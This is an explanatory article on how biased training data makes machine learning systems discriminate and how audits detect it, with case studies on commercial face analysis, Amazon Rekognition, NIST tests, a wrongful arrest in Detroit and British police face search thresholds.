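# Discrimination from biased training data: audits and civil society responses

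## How biased data leads a model to discriminate, and how auditors detect it

Machine learning systems help decide who gets a job interview, who gets a loan and whom the police or a welfare office will investigate. They learn their rules from records of past decisions and measurements. If those records are skewed against a group of people, the system can treat them worse than others, even if nobody intends it and the system holds no record of anyone's race or sex. Journalists, academics and civil rights organisations audit such systems by testing them for unequal results. Their findings have contributed to lawsuits, complaints to regulators and campaigns for new laws.

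Most of these systems rely on supervised learning. The developer (the organisation that builds the system) gathers a large set of examples, called training data. Each example pairs some inputs, such as an applicant's years of experience, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as whether the employer hired that applicant. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average, but it does not test whether the labels were right. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". The finished model gives each new person a score, often a probability. The deployer (the organisation that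 uses the system to decide about people) acts on that score, for instance by accepting everyone above a cut-off.

### From skewed records to unequal decisions

That testimony summarised Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which became a standard legal analysis of the problem. On the technical side, Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argued that "biased data" covers too many different faults to be a useful term for anyone trying to fix one. They give the example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she narrows the gap by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to the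 candidates, and new ratings from the same source carry the same prejudice.

The smile detector suffered from representation bias, in which a model performs worse on a group because the data contains few examples of it. Sampling is the usual cause. Data from a smartphone app will under-count older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% of the images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it recognises a bridegroom less reliably in pictures from Pakistan or India. Perfectly fair sampling does not remove the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample, and errors on that 5% have little effect on the average error that training minimises. Barocas and Selbst add that the harm is worst where the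 signs of merit differ between groups. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones, the model will mostly learn to favour the younger ones' credentials.

The hiring model suffered from label bias, in which the recorded outcome is a less accurate or different measure of the true outcome for one group. (Suresh and Guttag use the broader term measurement bias, which also covers badly measured inputs.) For example, arrests are used to measure crime, although police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Diagnoses are used to measure disease, although doctors miss some conditions more often in women. Random recording errors tend to average out as examples accumulate, but errors that run against one group do not. Suresh and Guttag explain why collecting more data did not fix the hiring model by treating data collection as a series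 of functions. One draws a sample from the population, and others convert each person's true traits and outcome into recorded data. Collecting more examples changes only the sampling step, so if the fault lies in the recording step, every new example is distorted in the same way.

Historical bias is harder to call an error because the data accurately record a world in which a group was treated worse. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched reality would return almost only men. Google changed its results to show more women, but measuring the dataset could not have established whether Google should do so. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this value judgement in its definition of historical bias, which exists where a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive trait "but in principle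 it should not".

A developer may try to prevent discrimination by deleting race or sex from the inputs. The usual obstacle is proxy variables, which are inputs that reveal group membership even when the group itself is not recorded. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software estimated which workers would soon quit and found that distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance can also indicate a worker's race, so Evolv dropped it, while other companies kept using it. Neither choice is obviously correct, because distance did predict turnover, and Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no evident way to decide how closely an input must track a group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

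Finally, a model's decisions can create a feedback loop by shaping the data it is next trained on, which can allow an initial disparity to persist or grow. For example, if a factory monitors one group of workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, and the record will seem to justify closer monitoring.

Some discrimination comes less from the data than from how people design and use a model. Someone must define a "good" employee before a model can predict who will be one, and Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable definitions differ in how much they harm protected groups. Someone must also choose how detailed the inputs should be. An employer that looks only at the reputation of a candidate's university will overlook able people from groups that seldom attend famous ones, but collecting more detail costs money. A single model for everyone can fail where the same measurement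 means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag cite HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes whose levels vary with ethnicity and sex. People may also want different cut-offs for a model's scores. A police force may want to miss as few dangerous people as possible, while the residents it watches may care more about false accusations. Finally, a model may be used for something it wasn't designed to do. Courts, for example, have used scores built to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

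### A worked example

Several of these mechanisms can combine in a simple case. Groups A and B each send 1,000 applicants to an employer, and half of each group's applicants are qualified. In the past, managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A, 40% of those from B, and nobody unqualified, which gave 400 hires from A and 200 from B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, was therefore 40% for A and 20% for B.

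The employer now trains a model on these records. It deletes the group column but keeps a column for membership of a certain club, to which 90% of A and 10% of B belong, and which has nothing to do with merit. Among the qualified applicants the records look like this:

| Qualified applicants | From A | From B | Past hires | Estimated chance of hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club members | 450 | 50 | 360 + 20 = 380 | 380 / 500 = 0.76 |
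| Non-members | 50 | 450 | 40 + 180 = 220 | 220 / 500 = 0.44 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the employer accepts every qualified member and no one else. It selects 450 people from A and 50 from B, which are 45% and 5% of each group. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, falls from 0.5 under the managers to 0.11 under the model.

The model discriminates considerably more than the managers it learned from. They were prejudiced, but they still hired two in five of the qualified applicants from B. The model's cut-off turns a difference in probability into acceptance for qualified club members and rejection for qualified non-members. The smaller number of hires, 500 instead of 600, does not fully explain the drop in the ratio. If the employer fills the last 100 places at random from the qualified non-members, the two groups' hiring rates are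 46% and 14%, and the ratio is still only 0.30.

Ten times as many records in the same proportions would yield the same estimates, 0.76 for qualified club members and 0.44 for qualified non-members. A cut-off of 0.4 would admit every qualified applicant from both groups, if the employer had room for them. Removing the club column would give all qualified applicants the same score, 0.6. If the employer retrains the model on its own first round of decisions, the estimates become 1 for qualified members and 0 for qualified non-members, so any cut-off above 0 would exclude the non-members.

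### What the law counts as discrimination

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group more than others and is not adequately justified. European law has a close counterpart to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination.

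Disparate impact entered American employment law in 1971 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination. In 1991 Congress wrote a sequence of proof into the statute, which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that attacks the doctrine as the EEOC has applied it. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate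 impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The employer in the worked example has deleted the group column, so a claim of disparate treatment would be difficult unless someone had kept the club column deliberately to hide discrimination. Barocas and Selbst consider such masking possible but rare, since conscious prejudice is hard enough to prove without it. A disparate impact claim fits better. The rates of 45% and 5% meet the first step, and the model without the club column is an obvious alternative at the third. Tainted labels can weaken the claim at the second step, where an employer usually justifies a selection tool with a validation study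 showing that its scores correlate with some measure of job performance. If that measure is the opinion of the same managers, the employer may succeed in justifying the club column.

Sound data can raise a different problem. Barocas and Selbst divide the troublesome models into those that are "not good enough", which existing doctrine can in principle address, and those that are "too good", where a proxy accurately predicts something the job requires. They doubt that disparate impact law has a clear answer for the second kind. An employer also cannot simply correct the results by group. The New Haven fire department discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

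### Measuring a disparity

The four-fifths rule is a threshold for deciding when a gap between groups' selection rates is large enough to count. The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or an impact ratio under 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. In May 2023, the EEOC confirmed in *Title VII and AI* that the existing requirements may extend to selection tools that use AI. Auditors still use the ratio, although the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

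The four-fifths rule was only ever a rule of thumb. The regulation itself allowed smaller differences to count as adverse impact where they were significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The rule's main weakness is that it ignores sample size. If an employer picks five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6. One more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.8, so chance could easily account for the difference. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although chance could hardly produce a gap of 800 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), documents both problems in fairness audits generally. Audits raise false alarms in small groups, especially those that combine race, sex and age,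 and miss disparities in large ones. Ferrara would replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and gives no verdict below a certain size.

The ratio also does not account for whether the rejected people were qualified, but error rates do. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags as having it, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. In the worked example, where the trait is being qualified, the false positive rate is zero for both groups, while the false negative rate is 10% for A and 90% for B. Which error does harm depends on the setting. In hiring, a false negative means a qualified applicant loses an interview, while in policing, a false positive can bring an innocent person to the attention of the police. A system generally cannot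 equalise every such measure at once when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of each group that has the trait.

To calculate error rates, auditors need a record of the correct answers, and often the only record is the biased label. An auditor who has the old hiring decisions but no independent measure of qualification would calculate a false positive rate of 15% for A and about 4% for B. Each of these supposed false positives is a qualified person whom the managers rejected.

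### What each kind of audit can prove

A benchmark test runs a system on examples with known answers and compares the errors by group. Auditors can run it without access to the code, anyone with the same examples can repeat it, and it can firmly establish that a system performs worse for one group on those examples. However, Suresh and Guttag warn that a benchmark that under-represents a group will hide poor performance on that group, as will a single average score. Biased answers are a worse problem, because a discriminatory model can then score higher than a fair one. If the employer in the worked example tested its model against past hiring decisions, the model would agree with them in 83% of cases, while a rule that accepted every qualified applicant would agree in only 80%.

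Matched-pair tests give stronger evidence of what causes a disparity. The auditor submits applications that are identical in everything relevant to the job and differ only in a signal of group membership, typically a name. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this design on American employers and found that résumés with white-sounding names drew substantially more callbacks than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. Since only the name differs, it must account for any systematic difference in response. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. For that study, most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, language models wrote résumés for 100 base candidates for five jobs, with nine variants that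 each added a signal of, for example, sex, age or disability. Candidates' scores and their places on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every variant. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of the ranking's quality gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral baseline, which had no added signal, so some of them may be noise.

Matched pairs are limited because they test only the signal the auditor varies. In the worked example, changing the name on an application but not the club membership leaves the score unchanged, so a model with an impact ratio of 0.11 would pass.

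Analysis of real decisions would catch discrimination through proxies, because the selection rates of actual applicants include the effect of every proxy. Such an analysis proves a disparity, which then has to be explained. Ferrara notes that a raw gap may reflect a legitimate difference between the groups, and that totals can balance even when a model treats people unequally, if it does so on two features in opposite directions. Analysts usually respond by comparing similar applicants, so the result depends on which characteristics they hold constant. In the worked example, the employer accepts 90% of qualified applicants from group A and 10% from group B. Among qualified applicants who belong to the club, it accepts everyone from both groups, and among those who do not belong, it accepts no one. An analyst who treated club membership as a legitimate criterion would therefore report no discrimination.

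Records of real decisions are also hard to obtain. For six decades the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) collected yearly counts of large employers' staff by race, ethnicity and sex, but in December 2026 it voted to stop. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) explains that the counts were usually insufficient to prove discrimination, but they were among the first things investigators looked at. People affected by a decision may know even less. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged job advertising on Facebook in 2018, it had trouble identifying plaintiffs because users cannot tell which advertisements they were not shown.

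An auditor who can inspect the code and the training data can see where a disparity comes from. In the worked example, the auditor would find that the model was trained to predict the managers' decisions, that the club column shifts the score, and that club membership alone identifies an applicant's group nine times in ten. Ferrara describes a formal version of that last check, in which the auditor trains a second model to guess people's group from how much each input contributed to their scores. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Human decisions rarely leave such evidence. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) observes that human decisions are often so ambiguous that it is extraordinarily hard to know whether anyone has discriminated. A manager cannot reliably say what would have happened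 had the applicant been white. With a stored model, an auditor can change one input and rerun it to see whether the result changes.

Inspecting code and training data does not show how staff act on a score, and the absence of a race column is little evidence that the model is fair. Access is a larger obstacle. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) identifies trade secrecy as a central barrier to accountability, since companies treat their algorithms as property and courts have refused even criminal defendants the source code behind the evidence against them. Outside auditors have therefore mostly chosen their own inputs and examined the system's outputs, which they can do without permission.

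## Commercial face analysis and the audits that changed it

By 2017 several large companies sold software that guessed traits such as age or sex from a photograph of a face. Any programmer could send it pictures over the internet, so researchers could audit it without the companies' permission. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, told women from men. All three were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but two misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. The study became the standard example of representation bias in a commercial product, and campaigners soon cited it in arguments about police use of face recognition, although the study had not tested face recognition.

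### Gender Shades

The test sets of the time could hide such a failure. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was for years the main benchmark for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. IJB-A, a benchmark the US government released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its subjects had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for guessing sex and age, 86.2% of subjects had lighter skin.

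Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, built a more balanced dataset from members of parliament, who are public figures with photographs on government websites. They used international rankings of women's share of seats to choose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has 1,270 people, of whom 44.6% are women, 46.4% have darker skin and 21.3% are darker-skinned women.

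Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and a single category can cover many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. A dermatologist assigned the final types, and the researchers counted I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. The audit also had to use the companies' two labels, male and female, which exclude many transgender people.

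The error rates in May 2017 were as follows:

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%. Companies that published only their average accuracy could have advertised figures of 88% to 94%. Even separate figures for sex and for skin type would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ made the fewest errors on darker-skinned men, so skin type or sex alone could not explain its errors.

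Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which might have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose pictures were more uniform and whose skin types varied most. In this group, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Picture quality could not explain that difference. Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine the cause because none of the companies disclosed its training data, but they suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or gender presentations that were scarce in that data.

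### What the companies did next

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ received the paper in December 2017, two months before its publication. This early notice followed a practice from computer security, where researchers warn a company of a flaw before they announce it. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ after about six months.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller American firm Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

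| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, higher than those of all three companies named in the first audit. Public naming probably contributed to this difference, since each named company knew that its competitors were under the same scrutiny. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much they had improved since then.

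The repairs show that the gap was not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin. Accuracy rose both for darker-skinned women and overall, so the companies did not have to trade one for the other. IBM and Microsoft both cited broader training data, which fits the diagnosis of representation bias, but neither disclosed enough for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from that of new training methods. The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph, since the original paper contained enough information for anyone to rebuild the benchmark.

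Error rates also depended on which answers were counted. In their audit, Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found that IBM's software had an error rate of 17% on darker-skinned women. IBM's own figure was about 3.5% because it included only answers that the software gave with more than 99% confidence.

Amazon rejected the follow-up audit, partly on the ground that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. That distinction is sound, and it limits what either audit can prove about police searches. (Microsoft later abandoned the disputed task, announcing in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed sex and age.)

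### The Rekognition test

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It converts each face into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the software reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (matches between different people) but increases false negatives (missed matches).

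In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, an Amazon product that some American police forces were using. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the test cost $12.33 and used the default settings to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, just over 5%. The ACLU of Northern California emphasised that a disproportionate number of them were people of colour, including six members of the Congressional Black Caucus. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches. If the software had been equally likely to err on every member, a share that large would occur by chance in only 1% or 2% of such tests.

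Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. It considered that suitable for recognising everyday objects, but recommended at least 95% for police work. It soon raised that recommendation to 99%, and reported no false matches when it repeated the test at 99% against a much larger collection of faces.

The objection is serious because the number 28 depends on the threshold. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that two people are the same, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches. However, 80% was Amazon's default, and the product did not require police to change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon had promoted as a successful customer, said in 2019 that it did not use a threshold. Amazon's rerun also did not show how many true matches the software would miss at 99%. The choice of threshold later became central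 to British police testing too.

The test also shows how a tiny error rate adds up over many comparisons. Checking 535 members of Congress against 25,000 mugshots takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to roughly one in 480,000. Even at that rate, about one member in nineteen was falsely matched with a mugshot.

### The federal study

In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that evaluates face recognition software, published a far larger test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. NIST did this partly because people were citing Gender Shades as evidence against face recognition, and it wanted to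 find out whether face recognition had similar disparities.

Error rates differed between groups mainly in false positives, which often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negatives usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. The pattern for false negatives was less consistent, and in the mugshots Black people had the lowest rate.

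These differences matter because operators normally apply one threshold to everyone. A threshold that rarely produces false matches between Polish men may often produce them between Nigerian women. Grother and colleagues criticised earlier academic work for adjusting the threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates, which hides this problem.

Unlike most algorithms, several developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, probably because their developers trained them on many more East Asian faces. This is better evidence about training data than the repairs at Microsoft and IBM, because it involves recognition itself and several independent developers. It is still indirect, because NIST had no access to the training data, used the developer's location as a stand-in for it, and did not investigate causes. In NIST's announcement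 of the results, lead author Patrick Grother called them "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

NIST has since explained the uneven false positives more definitely. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, attributes them to developers' failure to train their algorithms on diverse data and to train them to equalise false positive rates between groups. The effect appears even in well-lit frontal portraits. Poor photographs do increase false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes darker skin.

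The gaps remain large in some recent software. For one algorithm in the 2025 material, the chance of a false match between two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Age and sex explain only part of that range. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, reports that the same algorithm's rates for men aged 20 to 35 still range from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on country of birth.

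Other developers have done much better. In 2019, some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. In NIST's newer search tests, the estimated false match rate for West African women was about 60 times that for European women with one algorithm and about 4 times with another. A buyer therefore learns little from general statements about face recognition. NIST advises owners to test their own system and set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

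A worked example from NIST shows how such gaps affect searches of a large database. Suppose the database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. A thousand searches for women who are not in the database would then produce about 200 false matches (1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001). A thousand searches for men who are not in it would produce about 8 (1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001), even though the database contains four times as many men. The chance that a single search returns at least one false match would be about 18% for a woman and 0.8% for a man.

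### The campaign against police use

The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded in 2016 to campaign against harmful AI systems, brought her findings to the public and to Congress. Other organisations used them to pressure particular companies. Civil rights groups wrote to Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, which announced in 2019 that it would not add face matching to its cameras for the time being. In 2018 a group of Amazon shareholders asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. A similar demand won only 2.4% of the shareholder vote the next year, while a milder proposal for an independent study won 27.5%. In spring 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the follow-up audit in an open letter and joined the call for Amazon to end police sales.

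Campaigners had more success with city governments. The ACLU was already promoting local laws that required elected officials to approve police surveillance technology. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition, and Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed within weeks. In 2022, however, New Orleans partly reversed a ban, and Virginia replaced its near-total restriction on local police with a law that allowed regulated use.

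Three large companies pulled back from face recognition in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM announced that it would leave the general face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than any new technical finding, but two years of audits had already supplied evidence for such restrictions.

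In May 2021, Amazon extended its suspension until further notice. In 2024, after the Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project involving Rekognition, Amazon denied that it had relaxed the policy. Microsoft kept its restriction and in 2024 added a similar one to its service for OpenAI's models. None of the federal bills from 2019 and 2020 became law, so Microsoft's 2020 condition was not met. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023, the company won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching for immigration officials and the police.

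The pauses also did little to stop police searches, because American forces mostly bought face recognition from specialist firms that made no such promise.

### Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. He had not been there. The Michigan State Police had searched a database using a blurred image from the shop's security camera, and the results included the photograph from his old driving licence. A detective then put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording, and she picked Williams.

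The first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a false face recognition match happened in Detroit. Others followed, including two more in the city, and the people arrested in all three Detroit cases were Black.

It is hard to say how much skewed training data contributed to Williams's arrest. In investigations like this one, police often set no similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that group differences in the false positive rate then don't matter, because every search for an absent person produces a full list of wrong candidates. The outcome depends on the people who review the list, who studies have found often perform poorly.

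The ACLU, its Michigan branch and a University of Michigan law clinic sued Detroit on Williams's behalf. The city settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or put someone in a line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour. The police also had to review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Most of these terms address what officers do with a match, so they would protect a wrongly matched person even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

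### Accuracy or a ban

Advocates who agree about the audits differ on how to respond. One group wants companies to make the software work equally well for everyone and governments to regulate its use. They have some reason for encouragement, since Microsoft nearly eliminated its gap within months and some of the fairest algorithms are also among the most accurate. In 2020, Buolamwini helped write a proposal for a federal office to oversee face recognition much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines.

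Opponents of the technology reply that equal accuracy could make matters worse for the people police already watch most closely. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in 2017, before the Gender Shades results, that Black people had no interest in helping such systems recognise them. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an investigation of about 100 police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to a face recognition search. The software has also become very good at finding people. Grother reported in 2026 that leading algorithms could pick out his 2004 portrait among 12 million other faces, even when the search photograph was in full profile.

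Collecting the more diverse training data that Gender Shades called for created a new grievance over privacy. After the audit, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on the website Flickr under open licences. These users had agreed to let others reuse their pictures, but they could not have known that IBM would use them to develop face recognition.

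For a while both camps could support a moratorium, which would give developers time to improve the software and opponents time to win a permanent ban. They divided when legislators proposed rules for using the technology. In 2020 Washington State passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that required agencies to publish reports on their face recognition systems, allow independent testing and in most cases obtain a warrant before using them for continuous surveillance. The ACLU's state branch opposed the law because it authorised the technology instead of stopping it.

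The disagreement is about which harm matters most. Better training data, stricter thresholds and rules like Detroit's can reduce false accusations, and audits can measure the progress. But if the greater harm is the power to identify anyone in a crowd, perfect benchmark scores would only increase the danger. Raji and Buolamwini came to accept much of this argument, warning that the potential for abuse remains even as the gaps in accuracy close. Williams took the same view soon after his arrest, writing that he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate.

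## British police face searches and the choice of match threshold

A dispute much like the one over Amazon's default threshold arose in Britain, where police search a national collection of about 19 million photographs to identify suspects. A government-commissioned test found that at some thresholds the software returned false matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the decision the next month because forces were getting fewer leads. The public learned of this more than a year later.

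### How a search works

Police forces across the United Kingdom share intelligence through the Police National Database. It has offered face searches since 2013, using software from the German company Cognitec. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searchable photographs are custody images, which police take of people they detain. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that these images include large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime.

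In what police call retrospective facial recognition, a search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account. The software scores each custody photograph for its similarity to the probe image and returns a candidate list of the closest faces. A trained operator can limit the list by number, by a threshold score or both. The operator examines the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist.

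Two rates describe how well such a search works. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return a list containing the right photograph. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Every such candidate is the wrong person, and with no threshold the rate would be 100%.

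### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results on 4 December 2025. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The volunteer's own portrait was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914.

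Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, with almost no errors for any group. But it gave high scores to false matches more often for some groups than for others. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects combines a rate of 9.9% for women with a rate of 0.4% for men.

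At these rates, 1,000 searches for people of each group who are not in the database would produce a false match in about 0.4 searches for white people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. The table gives the equivalent figures at each threshold, and the number of correct matches the software would miss in 1,000 searches for people who are in the database.

| Threshold | Correct matches missed, everyone | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black women | Black men |
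|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 385 | 62 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 716 | 268 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches per 1,000 searches and prevent a false match in 87 of every 1,000 searches for Black women. That looks worthwhile, but going on to 0.90 would lose another 55 correct matches to remove the few false ones that remain. The missed matches would also affect some ethnic groups more than others. At 0.90 the software failed to return the right photograph in 17% of searches for Black men, against about 2% for Asian people and 9% for white people. A missed match may leave a victim's case unsolved, though it does not cast suspicion on an innocent person.

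Campaigners have often quoted the hundredfold difference in false match rates between Asian and white subjects at a threshold of 0.8. The white rate is very imprecise because its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which is about what a single false match would produce. The difference is still far too large to be chance, but the ratio is unstable. It is about 8 to 1 at 0.75 and about 4 to 1 at 0.70, where many more people of every group are wrongly listed.

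The absolute numbers do not predict the results of police searches either. The real database has a different ethnic make-up and about a hundred times as many photographs, which would normally create more chances of a false match at the same threshold. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The laboratory warned that image quality can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

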